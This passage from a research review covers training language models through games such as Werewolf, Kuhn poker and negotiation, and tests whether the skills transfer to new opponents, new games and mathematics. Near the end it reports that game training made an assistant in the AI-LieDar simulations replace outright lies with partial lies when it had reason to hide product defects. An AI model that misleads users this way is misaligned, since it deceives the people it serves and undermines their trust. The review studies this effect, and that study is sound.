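A model's past versions may be too similar to each other to prepare it for unfamiliar opponents. Ananda Kumar (2026) examined this in *ALPHA-KITTEN*, using small neural networks, not language models, that play the card game Exploding Kittens. Two training recipes differed only in that one set a minimum frequency for choosing fixed outside opponents instead of the network's own past versions. Networks trained with this minimum did better against a random player, a rule-based program and two language models. The language models won 7.3% of games against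 them, compared with 14.8% against networks trained without it.

Yet the same players ranked 17.7th on average in a tournament of 20 trained agents, while players from the recipe without the minimum averaged 14th. The study ran each recipe with only one random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It also found cycles among the top 20 agents of a larger tournament. In 15% of the trios drawn from them, each agent beat one of the others and lost to the third. A single rating cannot capture such cycles, and the best opponent pool depends on whom the model will eventually meet.

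### Steering an opponent that learns

When the opponent is also learning, a move affects both the current score and what the opponent will do after its next update. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained their shaper with ShapeLLM, which updates the shaper less often than its opponent, so the shaper's reward includes the results of changing the opponent's behavior. The table shows average points per round after training.

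| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In chicken, a player gains by going straight while the other swerves, but both suffer if neither swerves. Two ordinary learners settled on one player going straight, and which player did so varied from run to run. The shaper almost entirely stopped swerving early in training, and its opponent learned to give way.

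The prisoner's dilemma took longer. The shaper cooperated often at first, then much less, then held steady at a level that kept the opponent cooperating. Finally, it cooperated even less, until it was defecting almost all the time. Its opponent still cooperated and earned 0.10 points per round, when it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting.

In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, but the shaper's opponent lost almost every round. The theoretical protection in zero-sum games did not help this learner because its regret was high. Two ordinary learners scored near zero against each other, but this did not show that they were safe from exploitation, because two equally predictable players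 can also break even.

In the stag hunt, the same ability benefited both players, because the shaper could reach its highest payoff only if its opponent cooperated. The shaper led its opponent to hunt stags with it, an outcome that two ordinary learners rarely reached.

The running count of past outcomes in its prompt could by itself have given the shaper an advantage. To check this, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a summary of the current game but left its update schedule unchanged. The extra information alone did not reproduce the effect.

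All these experiments used one 2-billion-parameter model that answered with a single token and no written reasoning. Neither player learned during the final tests, so the results do not show how long an opponent that kept learning would remain exploited. An opponent that occasionally tried defecting would learn that defecting earned it more reward, and a model able to write out its reasoning could work this out from the payoffs in its prompt.

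## Order of training: imitation first, staged rewards and mixtures of games

In machine learning, a curriculum is a plan for what a model trains on and when. In game training, the term covers imitating recorded play before reinforcement learning, changing the rewards or opponents as the model improves, and training on several games at once.

### What imitation supplies

A model that can't produce a legal move has no wins to reinforce, so imitation first gives it the format and a basic strategy. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on three team games with hidden roles, including a version of Werewolf. The model first imitated turns from 292 games that stronger models had won, which raised its win rate against Gemma-3-27B from 33.3% to 56.7%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to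 81.1%. Imitation also cut the share of incoherent speeches from 17% to 5%, but it rose to 11% after reinforcement learning.

Some models can do without this stage. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, used only reinforcement learning to train four Gemma 4 models as sellers in contract negotiations. A deal scored between 0 and 1, and a failure to agree scored −0.3. The 31-billion-parameter model gained 0.078 points, while the smallest, with 2.3 billion parameters, gained only 0.001. That small gain doesn't show that small models need demonstrations first, because with triple the learning rate the smallest model gained about 0.037 and the 4.5-billion-parameter one 0.089. All four had already learned to follow instructions, so they had less to gain from demonstrations of the required format than a base model would.

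Dai and colleagues used imitation only as a warm start because it requires so much data. They cite an estimate that mastering Leduc Hold'em by imitation alone takes at least 400,000 recorded actions, even without written reasoning.

### What imitation can spoil

Arumugam and colleagues had their models imitate scripted players before training with SEPO. The table shows estimated exploitability before imitation, after imitation, and at the SEPO checkpoint they chose to report.

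| Game | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.625 → 0.625 → 0.625 | 5.000 → 3.125 → 1.250 |
| Auction | 0.146 → 0.000 → 0.021 | 0.042 → 0.250 → 0.125 |
| Negotiation over ten points | 0.000 → 3.000 → 2.000 | 1.500 → 2.000 → 0.000 |
| Negotiation over several items | 0.063 → 6.031 → 0.141 | 0.781 → 1.719 → 2.031 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.211 → 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.705 → 0.347 → 0.000 |

The researchers write that imitation consistently weakened resistance to exploitation across all games, although they note that Gemma reached zero in Kuhn poker. Their own figures show a narrower effect. Imitation made exploitability worse in five of the ten cases, better in four and no different in one. (Another table in the paper has Gemma getting worse in the prisoner's dilemma too, from 0.703 to 0.828.)

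The harm from imitation mostly matches how the scripted players behaved. Imitation made both models more exploitable in both kinds of negotiation, and in the ten-point version, half of the demonstrations came from players that split evenly or conceded. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, 55% of the demonstrations came from players that punish defection and 27% from one that always defects. In Kuhn poker, 45% came from a near-equilibrium player, and both models improved.

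Some of the apparent damage may be harmless. Accepting two points from a player that always demands eight raises the opponent's payoff, and therefore the exploitability estimate, but it also earns the model points. Qwen's average payoff in this game rose after imitation from 1.08 to 1.75, while breakdowns fell from 70% to 57%. In the negotiation over several items, however, its exploitability rose and its payoff fell from 6.71 to 5.41.

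Imitation can also reduce the variation that reinforcement learning needs. Arumugam and colleagues found that their imitation-trained models often made the same moves in every attempt, which leaves GRPO without a learning signal. Bergemann and colleagues concluded from their haggling experiments that the two stages can also teach a model opposite behaviors.

### Limits first, profit later

Bergemann and colleagues propose a staged reward as a remedy. The model would first learn to respect its reservation price and then to maximize its surplus. They do not give a formula, but the table shows one simple version for a buyer with a budget of 50 and a seller with a cost of 40.

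| Outcome | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Deal at 42 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Deal at 49 | 1 | 0.1 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Deal at 52 | −1 | −1 |

The first stage has to reward acceptable deals, or a buyer that always walked away would get the top score. But it gives the same reward for a price of 49 as for 42, so the buyer may learn to accept the first offer within its budget, which the second stage would then have to undo. The second stage also has to keep the penalty for overpaying, since the buyer could otherwise start going over budget again.

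A fixed reward may produce the same order of learning without staging. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a buyer with one reward throughout, and it learned to stay within its budget long before its prices stopped improving. Staging would be worthwhile only if rewarding profit from the start interfered with learning the budget limit.

*R^3* (2026) describes a staged reward for a task outside games, rewriting advertisements that break the rules. The first stage rewards only compliance, which encourages heavy rewriting, and the second adds rewards for keeping changes small and staying coherent. The early over-editing resembles the buyer's early softness. No published experiment appears to have compared staged with fixed rewards in a language game.

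### Opponents that get harder

In self-play, opponents get harder as the model improves, but nobody controls how fast. Deliberate schedules of rising difficulty seem to be untested in language games. The closest 2026 experiment is in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, where language models compete on mathematics problems. A schedule that gradually shifted toward harder opponents scored 0.878, compared with 0.861 for one that concentrated on the hardest opponents and 0.857 for a single model trained without opponents. A schedule of falling difficulty scored 0.865, but it ran for eight iterations and the rising one ran for two, so the results don't show which direction is better.

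*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared training opponents in a card game. The agent did best when trained against its current self, slightly worse against a pool of its earlier versions, and also worse against a fixed strong strategy. The study attributes this to the steadily increasing difficulty of self-play, and suggests that the pool's variety might help in a longer training run.

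### Several games at once

Liu and colleagues trained one model on all three SPIRAL games and three specialist models on one game each. The table shows win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, in percent.

| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Simple Negotiation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.5 | 21.5 | 15.6 | 18.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 56.6 | 24.4 | 30.5 | 37.2 |
| Kuhn poker specialist | 31.0 | 48.5 | 28.7 | 36.1 |
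| Negotiation specialist | 27.7 | 16.8 | 39.1 | 27.9 |
| Mixed model | 54.3 | 53.9 | 33.2 | 47.1 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 52.7 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 49.1 |

The mixed model came close to the specialist in tic-tac-toe, beat it in poker and lost to it in negotiation. Every run lasted 400 steps, so if the program drew the games evenly, the mixed model played only about a third as many games of each kind as a specialist did. Less practice could explain its weaker negotiation but not its better poker, which suggests that training on the other two games helped its poker. Both gaps are only five or six points, though, which would be no more than about two standard errors even with 500 test games per result. A mixed run of 1,200 steps would show whether the negotiation gap closes with equal practice.

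Training on a mixture of games seems to keep a model from becoming too narrow. The negotiation specialist won 16.8% of its poker matches, fewer than the base model and about half as many as a random player. In Yuan and colleagues' study, a model trained on three games scored almost as well in Mini Hanabi as one trained on Mini Hanabi alone.

The last row of the table shows that the instruction-tuned model, which had no SPIRAL training, did slightly better on average than the mixed one. Much of what the base model gained from games may therefore be general competence that ordinary training also provides.

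Designers also have to choose how much of the training comes from each game. He and colleagues gave their three games equal weight, with 12 starting positions from each in every update. *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (2025), which trained models by imitation on eight card games, gave the more complex games a larger share of the data.

### One model in every role

A single game can also be a mixture, if the model has to learn several roles in it. In OMAR (One Model, All Roles), Jiang and colleagues use the same weights for every participant in a conversation. At each turn, the program prompts the model once for each participant with the shared conversation and that participant's role and goal. It then adds all the replies to the conversation together, so the participants in effect speak at the same time.

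Rewards arrive when the conversation ends. The program first uses a second network's predictions of the result to calculate an advantage for each turn. It then treats that advantage as a reward at the end of the turn and calculates advantages for the individual tokens. This avoids the very noisy estimates that come from passing one final reward back through the whole conversation token by token.

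In Werewolf, each winner got a reward of 1 and each loser 0, and players eliminated early got 75% of their team's reward. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when the trained model played that role. Jiang and colleagues also report that 59% of surviving werewolves concealed their identity well, compared with 35% of eliminated ones. This comparison links concealment to survival but doesn't show that the model learned concealment through training.

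They trained a second model on SOTOPIA, a set of role-played conversations between people with conflicting goals, such as two traders who disagree about the price of apples. The trained model scored higher than the base model, especially for seeking compromise. But GPT-5 judged both the training and the test conversations, so the model may partly have learned to match GPT-5's scoring preferences.

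He and colleagues compared this arrangement with a more cautious one. A model that played both teams improved as fast as the others at first, and after 40 steps it won 68.6% of matches in the games it was trained on. Near step 90 it collapsed, producing replies that ran to the length limit, and restarting did not help. A model that controlled one seat, with frozen teammates and a frozen opponent, finished all twelve runs without collapsing. Jiang and colleagues likewise report that their training fails easily without a warm start, checks on the quality of each turn and early stopping.

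### When to stop

More training can make a model worse. In Kuhn poker, SEPO runs with a KL coefficient of 0.01 fell into degenerate betting at late checkpoints, so Arumugam and colleagues raised the coefficient to 0.2 and lowered the learning rate. Qwen's estimated exploitability still rose from zero at step 75 to 0.847 at the end. They attribute this rise to drift away from the reference model. But Qwen's payoff also rose over the same period, as expected if the exploitability penalty canceled out of the update and training optimized only payoff.

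A model can get worse in other ways while its score rises. Tabacof and Joglekar trained their smallest seller at ten times the usual learning rate, and its score rose by 0.050, but 91.6% of its turns leaked fragments of its formal commands into the message the buyer read. Their reward penalized only commands that the program couldn't parse, so these leaks went unpunished if the command itself was valid. In He and colleagues' main run, the win rate on the trained games rose from 81.1% to 85.6% between steps 180 and 240, while results on held-out games got worse.

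Jiang and colleagues stop training when many turns fail their quality checks or when the model's output keeps getting more random. When Li and colleagues used SPIRAL's baseline on their large collection of games, the checkpoint that scored best on reasoning tests usually came early, within the first 40 steps.

Picking the best-scoring checkpoint afterwards overstates its performance. If four checkpoints are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score is on average about one standard deviation too high. Arumugam and colleagues report their best checkpoints, based on 20 episodes per opponent. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026), on a small agent that is not a language model, retests its chosen checkpoint over 2,000 games and still warns of "the optimism of a chosen maximum".

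He and colleagues chose their main checkpoint by its results on the same held-out games they report, and they acknowledge that a separate set of validation games would have made the choice independent of those results. Tabacof and Joglekar avoided this problem by fixing checkpoints by number of training steps, although this meant testing one model 24 steps after its peak.

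## Transfer to new opponents and new games

Researchers can test a model trained on Kuhn poker against a new opponent in the same game, in a related game such as Leduc Hold'em, or in a quite different one, such as a dice game. These tests should be considered separately, because success in one is weak evidence of success in the others. In all of them, a higher win rate may reflect better strategy or only that the model no longer forfeits games by making invalid moves.

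### New opponents in a familiar game

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer against a single frozen seller, then tested it against GPT-5.4 and three hostile sellers. One hostile seller begged for a higher price, one insulted the buyer and one refused nearly every offer. The table shows average rewards, with deal rates in brackets.

| Seller | Trained buyer | Untrained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
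|---|---|---|---|
| Training seller | 0.766 (92%) | 0.013 (73%) | 0.402 (92%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 (75%) | −0.274 (61%) | 0.182 (91%) |
| Begging | 0.695 (77%) | −0.017 (59%) | 0.380 (89%) |
| Insulting | 0.499 (73%) | −0.158 (35%) | 0.227 (64%) |
| Unyielding | 0.117 (40%) | −0.369 (1%) | 0.026 (7%) |

(For the last two sellers, the paper's main text gives GPT-5.4 lower rewards as a buyer, 0.126 and −0.001, than the appendix figures used here.)

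The hostile sellers are the training seller with an extra paragraph in its prompt, so GPT-5.4 is the only seller that is a new model. It was a tougher seller for every buyer, but the trained buyer still earned about twice as much as GPT-5.4 did as a buyer, the same ratio as against the training seller. That lead should have shrunk if the trained buyer had learned only its training seller's weaknesses. However, the trained buyer's deal rate fell from 92% to 75%, while GPT-5.4's rate as a buyer hardly changed. The trained buyer's very low offers suited a seller that concedes easily, and a softer approach might have earned more from GPT-5.4.

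The trained buyer probably captured about 54% of the surplus in the deals it closed with GPT-5.4, compared with 84% against the seller it trained against. The paper reports a surplus share of 0.408 against GPT-5.4, the same as the buyer's reward, so this figure probably counts failed negotiations as zero. If it covered only completed deals, as the paper defines it, the reward would be about 0.31.

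Part of the improvement came from staying within budget rather than from better bargaining. Against GPT-5.4, the untrained buyer offered more than its budget in 32.4% of negotiations, losing 1 point each time, and the trained buyer never did. Offers over budget account for almost half of the difference between the two buyers' rewards against GPT-5.4, and nearly three quarters against the unyielding seller.

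Deception is a harder test of transfer because a lie has to fool a particular listener. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on team games in which a hidden side, such as the werewolves in Werewolf, tries to avoid detection by the majority. It played only against Gemma-3-27B during reinforcement learning. The table compares its win rates over six games against Gemma and against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played in training.

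| Side the trained model plays | Opponent | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority | Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden | Gemma-3-27B | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden | Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The trained model kept all of its gain in finding hidden players but none of its gain in hiding. A likely reason is that the majority wins largely by voting together, which depends more on its own members than on the opponent. The trained model also played every member of its team in these tests. In one game, a villager accused two players, and the other three villagers repeated most of the speech word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name as the werewolves' target. All four then voted out a werewolf. Teammates running a different model might not coordinate this way, and the head-to-head tests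 did not include mixed teams.

The early gains did not depend on training against Gemma. After 40 steps, the model that He and colleagues trained by self-play, with no games against Gemma, beat it about as often as a model trained against it. In the haggling study by Bergemann and colleagues, results against the unfamiliar o3-mini were also similar to those against the training opponent.

In all these studies, the researchers chose the test opponents. In the MindGames competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, described in *MINDGAMES* (2026), 944 agents from 76 teams played each other instead. The games were Colonel Blotto (dividing troops between battlefields), a three-player prisoner's dilemma, Codenames (a word game) and Secret Mafia (a relative of Werewolf). One division allowed only open-weight models with at most 9 billion parameters.

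Entries ranged from fine-tuned models to prompted systems with memory and code. The organizers found that following the rules was still a major bottleneck and that the best systems repeatedly relied on scaffolding (extra structure around the model). An entry's rank therefore reflects the whole system, not just the effect of training. In Secret Mafia, a few models made so many errors that the ranking partly measured which models best survived other players' mistakes. Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma gave cleaner results.

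### Larger versions and close relatives of the training games

Liu and colleagues tested their SPIRAL model on enlarged versions of its three training games. The table compares its win rates with those of the base model and of a model trained to imitate winning games.

| Game | Base model | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe on a 5×5 board | 5.5% | 17.8% | 27.3% |
| Kuhn poker with five cards | 21.9% | 28.6% | 50.1% |
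| Negotiation over eight resources | 5.5% | 8.7% | 31.0% |

On the new games, the self-play model's average win rate was about three quarters of its average on the original games, while the imitation model's was less than half of its own. Both models had learned the format of the original games, so the comparison favors reinforcement learning. But without a count of illegal moves, it is unclear whether the imitation model chose worse moves or made illegal ones more often.

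Yuan and colleagues held out three games, each similar to a training game but more complex. These were Connect Four (similar to tic-tac-toe), Leduc Hold'em (Kuhn poker) and Simple Hanabi (Mini Hanabi). The opponents were a search program in Connect Four and a near-equilibrium player in Leduc Hold'em. A score of 100 is the best possible result. The untrained model's scores in the table come from its raw results and the reported gains.

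| Qwen3-4B trained on | Connect Four | Leduc Hold'em | Simple Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No games | 15.7 | 25.9 | 13.9 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 22.8 | 43.0 | 29.8 |
| Kuhn poker | 20.2 | 63.0 | 29.4 |
| Mini Hanabi | 16.3 | 46.2 | 33.9 |
| Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker | 17.9 | 30.0 | 11.5 |
| All three | 20.0 | 54.6 | 36.8 |

Among the models trained on one game, the one trained on the related game scores best in each column, as expected if strategy transfers. But in Simple Hanabi, training on tic-tac-toe or poker, neither of which involves cooperation, produced more than three quarters of the same gain. That part of the gain is more likely to come from general habits such as giving short, readable answers, which help because an invalid reply ends the game at once.

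Training on tic-tac-toe or poker alone gave a Simple Hanabi score of about 30, but training on both gave 11.5, which is lower than the score with no training. Large differences between training runs are a more likely explanation than the one Yuan and colleagues give, which is that training included no cooperative game. The two single-game models weren't trained on a cooperative game either. Such large differences make any one row of the table uncertain.

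Luck adds to the uncertainty in Leduc. The gain of 28.7 points from training on all three games is roughly 0.26 chips per hand. If single hands vary by about 4 chips and each model played 1,000 hands from each seat, the gain is only about two standard errors.

Results from an 8-billion-parameter model make it more likely that the gain is real. Training on the three games raised its scores from 10.5 to 21.6 in Connect Four, from 7.3 to 53.9 in Leduc and from 4.6 to 37.3 in Simple Hanabi. It had scored below the 4-billion-parameter model in all three games before training, and scored about the same afterwards. A larger model is unlikely to be much worse at strategy, so malformed or unfinished replies may have lowered its scores before training.

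In one of Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a tic-tac-toe specialist lost 14.3% of its Simple Hanabi games because a reply was too long. A version trained without a length penalty lost 27.3% this way and scored 20.1, compared with the specialist's 29.8. Because these games score zero, the extra overlong replies explain a little under half of the difference.

The clearest failure came from a Kuhn poker specialist trained against a fixed equilibrium player. It still played Kuhn poker fairly well but scored zero in all five other games. It lost every recorded game of tic-tac-toe, although a player making random legal moves should draw occasionally. This looks more like a failure to produce legal moves outside poker than overfitting to the opponent's strategy, which is how Yuan and colleagues describe it.

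### Social games that were not in training

He and colleagues trained on Werewolf, Undercover and Insider and held out three other hidden-role games. In Spyfall, the players look for a spy who doesn't know the secret location the others share. In Resistance, spies sabotage missions. In Chameleon, one player must bluff without knowing the secret word. The table shows percentage win rates against Gemma-3-27B before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning.

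| Model | Trained games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.2 → 48.9 → 80.8 | 19.7 → 32.5 → 36.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3 → 56.7 → 81.1 | 38.6 → 39.7 → 54.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.2 → 61.4 → 82.2 | 45.8 → 48.3 → 55.6 |

For the two larger models, imitation accounted for about half of the gain on the trained games but little of the gain on the held-out ones. For the smallest model, it accounted for three quarters of the held-out gain, perhaps because that model still had to learn how to take a turn. Adding a strategy guide written by GPT-5 to the untrained 4B model's prompt raised its win rate by 8.4 percentage points on the trained games and 4.2 on the held-out ones, though the held-out increase was not statistically significant.

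The 4B model's held-out gain is probably smaller than the table suggests, because He and colleagues chose that checkpoint by its held-out results. When they repeated the run, the held-out win rate reached 51.4% at step 60 but fell to 38.1% by step 180, slightly below the imitation model. Ten runs with about half as many games per update, all tested at a fixed step, averaged 45.8%. The typical gain from reinforcement learning may therefore be closer to 6 points than 15. The gains on the trained games were much more reliable, and a repeat run reached 81.4% on them.

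The model won held-out games more often after reinforcement learning than after imitation, even though its rate of malformed actions in those games rose from 0.6% to 5.9%. It must have played better in the turns where its actions were well-formed, at least against Gemma.

The rate at which majority players voted for a hidden player rose from 47% to 64% in held-out games. They also called for a vote on a named player in 32% of speeches, up from 8%. In Werewolf, the seer, who can secretly check other players' roles, announced the results more often. Some habits got worse. Nearly verbatim copies of earlier speeches rose from 19% to 43%, and in Chameleon the citizens gave away the secret word as their clue more often.

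Hidden players changed how they deceived. They accused players they knew to be innocent in 34% of speeches, up from 22%, but made fewer factual claims they knew to be false. An accusation is harder to disprove than a false factual claim. A similar change appeared outside the games, in AI-LieDar, a set of simulated conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a product defect. Outright falsification fell from 47% to 40% of conversations, but the model did not become more truthful, because partial lies rose from 27% to 39%.

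Some of the model's success in the held-out games depended on simple habits. In Resistance, a single fail card sabotages a mission. After 180 steps, the model's spies played one 98% of the time and won 52 of 60 games. After 240 steps, they played one only 60% of the time and won 27. Over the same period, Chameleon wins fell from 58 to 40. Together, the two roles won 43 fewer games, more than the net decline of about 35 across all the held-out games.

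According to He and colleagues, *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) found that rewarding only wins and losses does not reliably teach social deduction. That study instead trains models on separate objectives for reading and influencing other players. The two findings are compatible, because a model can win more games by coordinating votes and timing fail cards well without getting much better at working out who is lying.

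### Games of another kind

SPIRAL's other held-out games have little in common with its training games. In Snake, players steer snakes around a grid. In Pig Dice, a player keeps rolling to build up points but loses the turn's total on a 1, so the skill is knowing when to stop. In Truth and Deception, one player knows which statement is true and tries to mislead the other. The table shows percentage win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

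| Model | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.8 | 0.2 | 49.6 | 19.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 28.1 | 97.6 | 79.9 | 68.5 |
| Kuhn poker specialist | 27.7 | 98.8 | 81.6 | 69.4 |
| Negotiation specialist | 26.4 | 98.6 | 82.8 | 69.3 |
| Mixed model | 31.6 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 71.8 |
| Instruction-tuned model, no games | 25.2 | 97.6 | 75.5 | 66.1 |

The Pig Dice results cannot mainly reflect strategy, because luck matters so much that even a perfect player often loses to a sensible one. The base model's 0.2% win rate suggests that it could not make valid moves. This fits its training games, which lasted fewer than two moves on average. The 98% win rate against Gemini suggests that Gemini was also making some gross error, such as never stopping to bank its points.

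Matches between the specialists support this. The negotiation specialist beat Gemini 98.6% of the time at Pig Dice but won only 1.1% of games against the other two specialists. The poker specialist won 91.7% in the same matches, which Liu and colleagues see as a sign that skill with probabilities transfers. But a player who makes valid moves and banks points at reasonable times would not lose 99% of dice games, so the margins probably reflect elementary mistakes.

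The most informative comparison is with the instruction-tuned model, which had no SPIRAL training but matched almost 90% of the mixed model's gain over the base model on these three games. Over all six games, including the three used in training, it averaged 57.6% against 59.5% for the mixed model. The mixed model still led by 6.4 points in Snake and 8.5 in Truth and Deception. With 500 test games per result, these leads would be about two and three standard errors, so game training may have added something in Truth and Deception.

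He and colleagues also tested games less similar to those used in training, starting from models that could already follow instructions. They rated each model by its results in 17 competitive games against nine other models. Reinforcement learning raised the ratings by 80 Elo points for the 1.7B model, 42 for the 4B and 39 for the 32B, where a lead of 42 points corresponds to winning about 56% of games. The improvement came from hidden-role games, including those used in training, and, for the smallest and largest models, also from bargaining. Ratings did not change significantly in bluffing games, social-strategy games or matrix games like the prisoner's dilemma. This is better evidence than the Pig Dice result, and it suggests that what the models learned was mostly specific to hidden-role games.

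### Controls that would separate format from strategy

Researchers could start by reporting how often each player makes an invalid move, writes an overlong reply or loses normally, which would show how much of a win rate comes from forfeits. *MINDGAMES* provides a fixed set of high-ranking entries that make few errors, along with a tournament procedure that records who caused each failure. Running a model through this procedure before and after training would also test it against opponents that its developers did not choose.

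A stricter control would remove the format problem by having the program list the legal moves and play the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, for both the trained and untrained models. Any remaining difference in win rate would have to come from better choices of move. Researchers could also train a copy of the model on the same games for the same number of steps, but reward it only for valid moves. If this copy also won 98% of its Pig Dice games against Gemini, rewarding wins would have added nothing to the win rate in that matchup.

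SPIRAL's comparison should also include the instruction-tuned model retested on Snake, Pig Dice, and Truth and Deception after training on the three training games. It should include a player that makes random legal moves too, which Liu and colleagues report for the training games but not for these three. Because held-out results vary so much between runs, each condition needs several runs, with the checkpoint chosen on games outside the final test.

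## Transfer to mathematics and general reasoning

Liu and colleagues report that a model can get better at mathematics by playing tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, with no mathematics problems in its game training. They tested models on eight benchmarks. Six cover mathematics, including MATH-500 and the school competitions AIME and AMC. The other two are GPQA-Diamond, with graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, with multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The table shows average scores in percent. The imitation models learned by copying 25,000 games that Qwen3-32B won.

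| Model | Before | Imitation | Self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

Training only on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4% and produced nearly all of the gain. The result also held across three training runs, which averaged 44.5% with a margin of 0.5 points.

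The last two models in the table could already follow instructions or reason at length, and they gained much less. Llama started at only 23.9%, so its small gain was not due to a lack of room for improvement. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues report a rise from 74.1% to 75.9%, but the eight scores they print average 74.3% before training and 75.3% after, a gain of one point.

Game training also seems to teach a base model much the same skills as ordinary mathematics training. Reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 12.0 points, and training on games raised it by 10.5. If the two taught different skills, doing both might have added more than 20 points, but games followed by mathematics added 12.5 and mathematics followed by games added 14.1. The 14.1-point gain is about two points more than mathematics alone produced, though longer training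 could explain the difference, since no model spent the extra time on more mathematics.

### Counting reasoning patterns

Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to three habits: case analysis (listing the possibilities and working through each), expected-value calculation (weighting each payoff by its probability), and pattern recognition (looking for regularities, whether in an opponent's bets or in a sequence of numbers).

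They used GPT-4.1 to look for these habits in 290 games of Kuhn poker, selected mainly from wins, and in 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems. The texts came from the start, an intermediate point and the end of training. GPT-4.1 first read samples and named the recurring patterns, then marked which texts contained each one. The table shows how often it found them late in training.

| Pattern | Poker games | Mathematics solutions |
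|---|---|---|
| Case analysis | 72% | 71% |
| Expected value | 78% | 28% |
| Pattern recognition | 35% | 45% |

The researchers describe the first row as near-perfect transfer. But similar frequencies in two kinds of text do not show that one caused the other, since many mathematics problems require splitting into cases whether or not the solver has played poker. A rise during training would be more informative, but it could also come from the base model learning to write complete, orderly answers. That would probably make it both separate its cases more clearly and score higher, even if separating cases did not improve the score.

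The procedure also favored finding transfer. One prompt told GPT-4.1 that patterns present in both domains "show transfer" and asked it to explain why they transfer well. The case analysis category was also loose. In one printed example, the trained model answers a three-part question about the history of the universe under the headings Case 1, Case 2 and Case 3, but these are the parts of the question, not alternatives the model has to consider.

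A useful reasoning method may not carry over even to a harder version of the same task. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find inputs that make a short program produce a given output. On problems like those in training, the model worked backward from the output in 85% of its answers. On three harder sets, it did so in less than half and tried to guess whole answers instead. Adding training problems with only one solution nearly doubled the use of working backward and raised accuracy on the harder sets.

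Pang and Wang changed the training and measured the effect, so their experiment gives better evidence about cause than SPIRAL's counts. A similar test for SPIRAL would withhold the reward from wins whose reasoning contains case analysis and check whether the gain in mathematics disappears.

### Gains from random rewards

A more basic objection is that the game results may have contributed little to the improvement. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer.

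| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Answer format only | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, the 20% limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability. The upper limit never affects a token with a probability of 0.9, since a 20% increase would take it above 1, but a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. Random rewards raise and lower each token's probability equally often, but clipping limits the rare token's increases, so training strengthens what the model already tends to do. In Qwen2.5-Math, that includes a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.

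Others disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems that leaked into the model's original training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorized answers to particular layers of the network. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also reports that Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse under random rewards, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

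These findings apply only partly to SPIRAL. Its training uses clipping and goes over each batch twice, so the effect that Shao and colleagues describe could occur. But its main models are from the Qwen3 family, not Qwen2.5-Math, and their AIME 2025 scores rose, from 6.2% to 13.3% for the 4B model. Qwen3 came out after that competition, so even this test may be contaminated. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were mathematics problems, but when they were general chat requests, its scores barely changed on the MATH benchmark and fell on AMC. Game prompts contain no mathematics problems either, so random rewards on games would probably not produce a ten-point gain.

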